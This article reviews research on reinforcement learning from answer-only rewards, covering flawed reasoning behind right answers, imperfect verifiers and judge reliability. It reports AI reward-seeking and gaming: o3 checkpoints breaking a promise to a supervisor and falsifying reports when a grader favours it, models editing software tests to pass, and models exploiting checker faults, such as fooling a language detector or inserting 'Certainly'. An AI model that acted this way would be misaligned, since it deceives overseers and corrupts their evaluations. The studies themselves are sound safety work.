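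Under the equation, a trait can spread without causing success, as long as it appears more often in successful attempts than in unsuccessful ones. β need not be greater than α overall. For example, a model might write "two negatives always make a positive" before solving a subtraction correctly. If it tends to write this false remark in attempts that go on to use the sound method, the remark will spread with that method. This differs from reward hacking, because the reward need not favour the remark itself. Counting flawed positives would detect the remark, but changing the problem might not make the model fail, because its answer never depended on the remark.

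### When every attempt succeeds

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the reward, so training stalls once such groups become common. If the average success rate on a problem is μ, the probability that all G independent rollouts in a group succeed is μᴳ. For groups of 16, 61 percent have no failures at a success rate of 97 percent, as in the right-hand column of the first table, and 98 percent have none at a success rate of 99.9 percent.

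If 30 percent of the rollouts still use a flawed method by then, and that method always works on this problem, further training on the problem barely changes that share. Wen and colleagues saw flawed reasoning persist in this way on problems their model had learned to answer correctly nearly every time. They were using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, according to Gupta and Joshi, leaves out groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Leaving out these groups doesn't show which rollouts used sound reasoning.

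A group with no failures doesn't make the flawed method more common either, so this argument is only about why the method persists. The method isn't necessarily permanent, because training on other problems can still change how the same network answers this one. A problem on which the method fails, such as (-5) - (-8) for the subtraction rule, would restore the missing signal if some other attempts at it succeeded.

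But if the model almost always uses the flawed method, there may be no successful attempts. When the method always fails on a problem and the model uses it in 99 percent of its rollouts, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain a sound attempt. At 99.9 percent, fewer than 2 percent do. Every attempt in the other groups fails, so the model learns nothing from them.

Reward could make a flawed method harder to correct by making the alternatives rare. The formulas contain no separate term for past rewards, so two models that use the method equally often and are otherwise alike should take equally long to correct, even if only one has been rewarded for using it. That contradicts the strict version of the idea that rewarded habits outlast the reward. In a real network, though, past training might also affect how easily the model tries other methods, which the theorem leaves out.

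*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested what happens to rare alternatives. The models could use a key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer, which is sometimes the better choice. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the text the models first learned from, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch, and training closed 83 percent of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible choices. When the switch was rarer, training usually removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the models had given to the hammer.

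The experiment shows that a usually successful default can crowd out a better choice. It doesn't show flawed reasoning taking over, because using the key isn't an invalid step. In the successful runs, models learned the general rule of trying the other tool after the default fails, and applied it even to decisions in which they had almost never tried the hammer. This offers some hope for correction, since a model may not need to discover the sound method separately on every type of problem. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also examines how a model's starting tendencies affect later training, and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics".

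Small groups also reduce the credit a rare success receives. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a success would have an advantage of about 10 in a very large group. In a group of 16, a single success makes up 6 percent of the group, so success looks more common than it is and the advantage is only 3.9. Gupta and Joshi report more generally that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard problems and overestimates them on easy ones. Wen and colleagues avoid this by assuming large groups.

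### Answer checkers that make mistakes

So far, the verifier has made no mistakes. To allow for them, let its true-positive rate be the share of right answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's index, J, is the difference between them:

J = true-positive rate - false-positive rate

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. If its errors depend only on whether the answer is right, then for any method

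expected reward = false-positive rate + J × (chance of a right answer)

The false-positive rate adds the same amount to every method's expected reward, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. The difference between sound and flawed reasoning becomes J(α - β). For example, a verifier that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the difference in reward shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28, but sound reasoning still wins. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages again, though not their signs.)

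Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which Rad and colleagues predict that a model learns at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. The results of code-writing experiments broadly matched these predictions, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

When flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning (β > α), a more accurate answer checker increases the flawed method's lead. For example, if flawed reasoning is always right and sound reasoning is right 90 percent of the time, the flawed method leads by 0.1 with a perfect checker and by 0.07 with a checker whose J is 0.7.

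The formula also fails if a flawed method tends to produce the kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts 95 percent of right answers whichever method produced them, but accepts 5 percent of wrong answers from sound reasoning and 80 percent of those from flawed reasoning. With the same α and β as before, sound rollouts earn 0.86 on average and flawed ones earn more, 0.875. Yet if 30 percent of rollouts are sound, the verifier's overall J is still positive, at about 0.21. An overall index can't show that the errors favour one method, so a researcher would have to measure the verifier's errors separately for each method.

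A verifier's errors can also be similar across attempts at the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight rollouts of the same problem, though some of this may reflect how hard the problem was. An error that affects every rollout's reward equally does no harm, because subtracting the average reward removes it. A wrong answer key is more dangerous. On Wang and colleagues' sail problem, where the key was slightly wrong, J was negative and, as the theory predicts, the model learned the key's answer.

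J also depends on the model being checked. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. If it accepted 90 percent of right answers from both models, its J would be 0.58 for the weaker model and 0.07 for the stronger one. A check that favours sound reasoning at the start of training could therefore stop doing so as the model improves.

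### Easy problems that still expose mistakes

Even when sound reasoning is better, the difference can be too small to learn from. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* for a puzzle about two separate chains of n points. The model sees the links of both chains, in any order, and a starting point. It has to name the last point of the starting point's chain. It may write down intermediate points, but the reward depends only on the last point it writes. The proof covers a very simple transformer, the type of network behind language models.

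The efficient method is to follow the links forward, but a model can also earn nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the efficient method. Jumping to the other chain is a real mistake, but the model might still jump back and finish in the right place. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' analysis, a long jump leaves the model equally likely to finish on either chain, so an attempt with this flaw succeeds half the time.

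How much reward a model gains by making this mistake slightly less often depends on the length of the problem. If a model follows the links forward but has a 10 percent chance of a long jump at each step, it has a 59 percent chance of completing five steps without one, and so gives the right answer about 80 percent of the time. Over 50 steps, it almost certainly jumps and is right only 50.3 percent of the time. Cutting the chance of a jump to 9 percent raises its reward by 1.7 percentage points on the short problem and by about 0.2 on the long one.

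Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if enough training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns to move forward at almost every step. The time this takes grows with the square of the chain's length. The model can then apply the skill from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than those in training. If every training problem starts far from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

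They also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, using systems of equations in which one variable depends on others. A model trained only on problems of difficulty 15 scored 52.9 percent on new problems of that difficulty. Training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 percent, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 percent. The easy problems helped even when they kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, so variety alone is less likely to explain the gain.

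But easy problems can also hide a wrong method. A pupil who always borrows from the leftmost column will still get two-column subtractions right, because that is the only column to borrow from. In the chain puzzle, jumping to the other chain causes errors on both short and long problems, and the effect is clearer on short ones. An easy problem is useful for this purpose if it needs the same sound method as a hard one and the likely wrong methods fail on it. When Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a model only on very easy problems, it failed on hard ones.

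The proof of the positive result also assumes that the model already moves forward more often than backward, so training strengthens an existing tendency. A model that started out wandering might keep wandering and still earn rewards. In a simpler version of the equation task, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the efficient method. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would have happened from a worse starting point.

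### More varied training

Mixing many kinds of problem should weaken a rule that works on only one kind. With 100 equally common kinds, such a rule can earn credit on 1 percent of the training problems, while a sound general method can earn credit on all of them. But a flawed strategy that works on many kinds of problem would also benefit from the variety.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way of measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will earn the reward and does that.

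*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very rare start if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

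A model that seeks reward may solve the problem properly if the checker is good, but if the checker is weak, it may look for outputs that pass without a proper solution, like the lists of trains in Helff and colleagues' experiment. So varied problems can protect against narrow wrong rules, but training still needs a check that rejects wrong methods. A toy model can't show how strong this effect is in practice.

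### Memorised answers

Wen and colleagues state that their theorem explains learning on the training problems but gives no guarantee for new ones. For example, a model that has memorised the answer to a training problem can write any reasoning and still be right, so β is 1 on that problem. Training would therefore favour memorising over a sound method that sometimes slips. Even a training set full of problems that expose the subtraction rule would not expose memorising, because only a new problem can do that.

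Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a pattern that fits this argument. They trained several models on eight problems and recorded when the reward came within 1 percent of its maximum. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point after 302 steps, and by then its score on a test of 500 other problems had risen by 29.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached it sooner, after 55 steps, but its test score had risen by only 10.8 points.

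The Llama models wrote more varied outputs throughout training, so a lack of variety doesn't explain their smaller gains. They lacked reasoning that supported their answers. How well a model's reasoning supported its answers before training predicted whether it would improve on new problems, while variety alone did not. The Llama models' training reward was also much the same when many of the answer keys were wrong, which suggests that they were memorising the keys' answers, right or wrong.

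Comparing Qwen with Llama can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained versions of one Llama model to imitate either full worked reasoning or only final solutions to the same problems, before the reward training. Imitating worked reasoning made the model's steps support its answers better, slowed the rise in reward and led to improvement on new problems, while imitating final solutions alone did not. This is better evidence that a model's starting methods affect what it learns from answer-only rewards, although it doesn't show that α was greater than β in the successful runs.

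## Measurements of reasoning during training runs

To find out which methods spread in practice, researchers have followed ordinary training runs and inspected the reasoning as well as the answers.

Ding and colleagues found that 20 to 40 percent of correct rollouts were flawed positives, but they measured this before the training run began. They had three models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), attempt DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge.

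In the researchers' training run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also on DAPO-Math, this share stayed at about 30 percent as accuracy rose. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because flawed positives were common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. They conclude that training does not easily move a model from unreliable reasoning to genuine problem-solving.

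A constant overall share doesn't establish this, because the share can stay the same despite improvement on every problem. In this invented example, half the problems are easy and half are hard.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems: attempts with the right answer | 80% | 100% |
| Easy problems: flawed share of right answers | 25% | 20% |
| Hard problems: attempts with the right answer | 10% | 50% |
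| Hard problems: flawed share of right answers | 70% | 50% |
| All problems: flawed share of right answers | 30% | 30% |

The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning falls on both easy and hard problems. But this share is higher on hard problems, which supply a ninth of the right answers early in training and a third later, and that shift cancels the improvement in the overall share. Researchers would have to follow the same problems throughout training to rule out this effect.

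### Following the same questions

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a larger and less specialised model, on the same problems with DAPO. For each question, they recorded how many attempts reached the right answer and how many of those had sound reasoning.

On questions that the model learned to answer correctly nearly every time, the share of right answers that came with sound reasoning rose during training. After 400 steps the median share was about 70 percent, so on half of these questions about 30 percent or more of the right answers still came with flawed reasoning. By then the model had almost stopped learning from these questions, as theory predicts.

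The average share of right answers with sound reasoning also rose on the harder questions, though slowly. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because on the easier questions it was close to 100 percent after 180 training steps, when a substantial share of the right answers still had flawed reasoning.

### Counting only soundly reasoned answers

A model can become more accurate by using its existing methods more reliably, without learning to solve anything new. Researchers often test for this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. Earlier work by Yue and others found that trained models score higher when K is 1 but that untrained ones catch up as K grows. They took this to mean that training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

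Wen and colleagues object that with enough attempts an untrained model can guess the answer. They tested models on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone making 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and sound reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) If C of G recorded attempts have the right answer, and D of those C also have sound reasoning, then:

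Pass@K = 1 - (G - C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 - (G - D choose K) / (G choose K)

Here "G choose K" is the number of ways to pick K attempts from G. Suppose four of ten attempts reach the right answer, but only one of those four uses sound reasoning. Pass@5 is then 98 percent and CoT-Pass@5 is 50 percent.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on Pass@K and then overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. One of the untrained model's right answers shows why the two measures differ. The task was to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD with its corners on a given curve. The model treated the rhombus as a square and then mistook the square's side for its diagonal. That square's BD² is 960, but the square of its side is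 480, which happens to be the right answer.

The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets of questions, which the untrained model could also solve soundly given enough attempts. There was no improvement on a set with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues also found no lasting gain in mathematics on either measure for a smaller pair of models, where the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. Answer-only training can therefore extend what a model solves soundly, but it doesn't always do so.

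### How far the two studies conflict

At the end of training, about 30 percent of right answers had flawed reasoning in one run, and a median of about 30 percent did in the other. Ding and colleagues saw no change in the flawed share during training, while Wen and colleagues saw it fall.

The choice of questions could explain this, because the median of 0.7 covers a fixed set of questions that the model eventually mastered, whereas an overall share can include new right answers to hard questions, as in the invented example. The starting models could also explain it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had specialised training in mathematics, so it may have started at about the level that the general model reached only after 400 steps. The studies also used different judges. Running both judges on the rollouts from both runs, question by question, would show how much each difference matters.

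Neither run supports the strongest claims about answer-only rewards. Flawed reasoning didn't take over in either one, but it didn't disappear either.

### How reliable the judges are

Ding and colleagues tested their judge on right answers with labelled reasoning errors. Qwen3-32B found 91 percent of the flawed solutions, and 85 percent of the solutions it flagged really were flawed. If both rates held during training, its false alarms and misses would nearly cancel, and a measured share of 30 percent would mean a true share of about 28 percent:

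0.30 × 0.85 / 0.91 ≈ 0.28

An error of this size hardly matters for the level but matters more for the trend, because the judge's accuracy could change as the model's writing changes.

The researchers also took a 32-billion-parameter model that they had trained on answers alone and manually checked its reasoning for 20 right answers on each of three tests.

| Test | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to the judge |
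|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 10.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 45.7% |

Flawed positives are far more common on the multiple-choice test, where guessing is easier, in both the human ratings and the judge's. But with only 20 answers, a count of four is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 42 percent. These answers also came from a finished model on test questions, so they aren't a direct check on the 30 percent measured during the other model's training.

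Wen and colleagues ran a smaller judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, three times on each piece of reasoning. If the judge wrongly accepted flawed reasoning 20 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept it all three times in only 0.8 percent of cases. But a judge that misses an error because it doesn't know the relevant mathematics will probably miss it every time, so the real figure would be higher.

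The researchers also inspected cases by hand, concentrating on questions where a model had reached a few right answers and the judge had rejected the reasoning behind all of them. This check can reveal sound reasoning that the judge wrongly rejected, but not flawed reasoning that it wrongly accepted. A rise in wrong acceptances would look like an improvement in reasoning in the results. They acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors. This is less likely because the judge's verdicts did not affect the reward, so the model had no direct incentive to fool it.

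Ding and colleagues count a rollout as flawed if any step is invalid, which seems to include a mistake that the model later corrects. Wen and colleagues told their judge to count missing steps as errors. Few teachers would say that a pupil who corrected a slip or skipped a line had used a wrong method, so both studies probably overstate how often models use one.

In an experiment that relied less on the judge, Wen and colleagues trained new copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate rollouts from different stages of the run, then tested the copies on new problems. Copies trained on later rollouts generally scored higher, even when trained only on rollouts the judge had called flawed. The later flawed rollouts were evidently more useful than the earlier ones, a difference that a count of flawed positives can't show. But the tests scored only answers, so the copies may have learned the flaws along with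 useful habits.

### Rewarded attempts that never catch on

A model can keep reaching right answers to some problems by poor reasoning without learning to solve them. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied hard problems, those a model at first solved in fewer than 10 percent of its attempts. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model still solved it less than 10 percent of the time after training, even though some attempts had earned the reward. They trained each of three small models three times and counted a problem as unlearnable only if it met this definition in every run.

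Between 17 and 30 percent of the hard problems were unlearnable, depending on the model. Right answers to these problems often followed incoherent or mistaken steps, and the reasoning behind them was worse than on the hard problems the model went on to learn. This fits the prediction drawn from pupils that flawed positives are concentrated on particular problems. Difficulty is less likely to explain this gap than in most comparisons, because both groups of problems started below 10 percent accuracy.

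A shortage of rewarded attempts doesn't seem to explain why the unlearnable problems lag behind. Chen, He and Zhao had every problem contribute one right attempt and seven wrong ones to each update, reusing earlier successes where necessary. The unlearnable problems still lagged.

A possible explanation is that the model can't repeat a lucky guess as a method, so rewarding one raises the success rate only if the model memorises the answer. In longer runs, the reward on some of these problems rose sharply while performance on other problems fell, as one would expect from memorising. The results show that flawed attempts can be rewarded throughout training without becoming more successful. They don't rule out that a flawed style of reasoning spread among the failed attempts.

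### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Judges can assess only the method a model has written down. Yu and colleagues asked whether this written reasoning affects the answer and whether it contains enough detail for a reader to follow.

Their score for the first question is causal importance. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer when it has to answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then:

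causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a 90 percent probability throughout the reasoning, the score is 0. If the probability is 10 percent for the first half of the reasoning and 90 percent for the rest, the score is about 0.27 (using base-2 logarithms).

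The other measure is sufficiency. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and show what remains to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The results were almost the same when the researchers used GPT-4.1-mini instead.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Suppose a pupil explains an answer by writing "8 minus 5 is 3; there are negatives, so attach a minus". A reader would get -3 from this with or without the question, so the explanation is sufficient even though its rule is wrong. Low scores mean people can't learn the model's method from its working, whether or not the method is sound.

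During training, sufficiency fell on 17 of Yu and colleagues' 40 puzzle tasks, and causal importance fell on 19. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the tasks where accuracy improved less. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores, which suggests that training often builds on how the model already uses reasoning.

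The 50-point mark isn't a strict threshold. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection, accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 11 to 56 percent, yet causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task may matter more.

The researchers trained some copies to answer directly, and the results support this idea. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these copies finished about 5 points ahead on average. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 points. The models seem to have stopped relying on written reasoning mainly on tasks they could do without it.

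In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, with a reward that scored only its answers, not its reasoning. The instructions showed the model where to write its reasoning with the placeholder "reasoning process here". By the end of training, the model wrote only those three words as its reasoning.

Results also varied with model size. On most tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores for both sufficiency and causal importance. In the 7-billion-parameter version, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks.

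*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports a similar contrast on two problems where a program can check more than the final answer: scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest run of rising numbers one can make by deleting items from a list. The reward depended only on the answer, but the researchers also checked whether the model had identified the exact sequence of items. In scheduling, the trained model had about a 64 percent chance of getting the sequence exactly right at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 14 percent for the untrained model. On the subsequence problem, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning. Its answers became more consistent, but it remained poor at giving the exact sequence. The study didn't use a judge model, so a judge's errors can't explain the difference.

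Training may also do little for a model's ability to recognise mistakes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints (saved copies) as it trained on school word problems. They planted mistakes in reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. Given a mistaken example and a correct one, a classifier identified the mistaken one about 80 to 84 percent of the time, and this rate hardly changed during training. The result covers one small model, and a classifier can find information that the model itself doesn't use.

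### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also reach a right answer by a valid method through reward-seeking, and no check of the reasoning steps would find anything wrong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. (A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, such as a verifier.)

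They studied four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. To change a checkpoint's beliefs, they trained copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In another copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The difference between the two copies is the grader gap:

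grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) - (rate of double quotes when users prefer them)

The gap is negative if a model follows its users and positive if it follows its grader. The method works like a transfer test, because it creates a situation where two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour lead to different behaviour.

The researchers repeated this with other coding styles, and with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of users. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives averages over 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three pairings with the grader, while pairings without it changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, one would expect both kinds of pairing to change. The growth was clear on some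 tests and weak or uncertain on others.

The largest effects were on honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
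| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and its usual rate, before it saw any documents, was close to that. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass software tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other. After being rewarded for one kind of cheating, the models showed a wider tendency to follow the grader, at least in coding.

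The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The researchers accept that results could differ with other training set-ups.

### What tracking alone leaves open

Following a model through training can show whether flawed reasoning became more common, persisted or declined, but attributing the result to the answer-only reward requires a comparison run under a different reward. Yu and colleagues trained matched copies with and without reasoning, but both received the same kind of reward.

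Tracking the reasoning behind right answers also leaves out sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Qwen Pilot, Alibaba (2026), a team that also trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, found that models often reach a correct result, needlessly reconsider it and then change it. In one attempt, the model correctly reached 11, then "re-examined" the problem and answered 17. Such attempts lower the success rate of sound reasoning, and theory predicts that flawed reasoning spreads when it succeeds more often than sound reasoning.

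The share of right answers that have sound reasoning doesn't determine which success rate is higher. In both of these invented cases, half of all attempts are right, and 70 percent of the right answers have sound reasoning.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with sound reasoning | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate of sound reasoning | 70% | 44% |
| Success rate of flawed reasoning | 30% | 75% |
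| Effect of answer-only training, in theory | Sound reasoning spreads | Flawed reasoning spreads |

A researcher who inspected only the right answers would see no difference between the two cases. Judging the wrong answers as well would distinguish them, if the judge could recognise when a sound method had led to a wrong answer because of a slip.

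## Experiments that change the answer check

The simplest comparison run keeps the reward answer-only and changes just the answer check. Helff and colleagues did this with a check that had one large loophole, but many checks in everyday use have a lot of small ones.

Programming tasks suit this kind of experiment because the model's output is itself a procedure. A program can pass its tests but fail on other inputs, much as a pupil who always borrows from the leftmost column can get two-column subtractions right but longer ones wrong.

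### Three tests or a hundred

MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more for each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on 250 of the tasks. Programs earned the reward in one arm by passing the original tests, and in the other by passing only the extra ones. Both arms used the same tasks, settings and amount of computing, and each had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two models of similar size from other families, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama.

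Zhang preregistered the method and criterion for the main comparison before collecting the data. The weak tests would count as harmless on average if training on them lowered scores on 292 new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points, with the extra tests used to score both groups. The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The other two families also stayed within the margin.

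During training, however, the arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. Almost none of this advantage carried over to new tasks, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have overestimated the model's skill.

The small gap offers only limited reassurance, because neither arm improved much. Pass rates rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second set. Over all 292 tasks, the gain was about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of it.

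Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs from the first model that had earned a reward under the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48 percent had real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. A few tasks supplied many of the programs, so the true share with real bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 61 percent. Zhang audited programs from DeepSeek-Coder and Llama less thoroughly and found real bugs in 45 percent and 63 percent of them, respectively.

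Zhang could predict where these programs would appear by running a check before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. These failures, like the flawed explanations on Eedi, were concentrated on a few problems, and repairing the tests for 18 tasks would have removed about half of them.

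### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

Zhang thinks training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. The weak tests accepted wrong programs that the model was already writing. If the model had been learning to exploit the tests, it should have written such programs increasingly often or found new ways to pass.

Neither happened in these runs. The share of rewarded attempts that failed the extra tests was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference easily explained by chance. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and for nine of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among their accepted failures as among the trained models'. The trained model also didn't keep repeating one buggy program. On the task with the most accepted failures, all 55 programs with real bugs were different.

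Zhang ran the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama models for 800 steps to check whether 400 were too few, and again found no growth in the share. The result is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama the test would have missed a four-point rise more often than not.

The reward can make buggy programs more common among all attempts even if their share of rewarded attempts stays constant, as could have happened with flawed positives in Ding and colleagues' run. Zhang's result is good evidence that the model didn't come to prefer buggy programs to correct ones, but the reward may still have helped buggy programs replace failures. In the longer Llama runs, accepted failures rose, by one estimate, by 0.155 percentage points of all attempts per 100 steps, or about 1.2 points over 800 steps. In a second estimate, the rise was indistinguishable from zero.

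The pressure to prefer bugs did exist in some groups. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one accepted program, depending on the model, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that had failed those tests.

### Random mistakes

MBPP's original tests accept the same wrong program every time, but random checking errors vary from one attempt to the next, so a model can't learn to trigger them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors by training Qwen3 8B, a larger model, on MBPP and reversing all the test results for randomly chosen groups of rollouts.

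When up to 20 percent of groups were reversed, the model's average score late in training was within one point of the 89.0 percent it reached with correct results. At 30 percent it was about two points lower, and at 40 percent or more it was substantially lower. These estimates are rough. At 20 percent, the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The model can tolerate so many mistakes because most groups still point the right way. Reversing a group's results also reverses the sign of every advantage A in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

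(1 - p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A

On average, a good attempt receives a fraction 1 - 2p of its usual advantage, which is 60 percent at p = 0.2 and zero at p = 0.5. This fraction is Youden's index for these mistakes, so the result fits Rad and colleagues' prediction in *Rate or Fate?* (2026).

Mistakes on individual attempts did more harm than mistakes on whole groups, because they can change which attempts in a group look best. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10 percent of individual attempts, the best score was 86.4 percent. When they reversed every result in 10 percent of groups, it was 89.1 percent.

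They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 percent and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The model being trained may have been learning to write programs that the small judge wrongly accepted. But the researchers did only one run with each judge, and they note that their curves don't establish the mechanism.

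### Mistakes a model can learn to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific faults into a checker to see which ones a model would learn to use. They trained OLMo3-7B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and used new problems throughout, so the models couldn't earn rewards by memorising answers.

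| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Rises, then stops short |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stops short |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

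Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the models found other ways to get their answers accepted. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words until the language detector misidentified the language.

Accepting near misses stopped the models from improving. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so nearly every attempt earned the reward and the models had almost nothing left to learn from. The reward did not favour exact arithmetic over the models' rough arithmetic.

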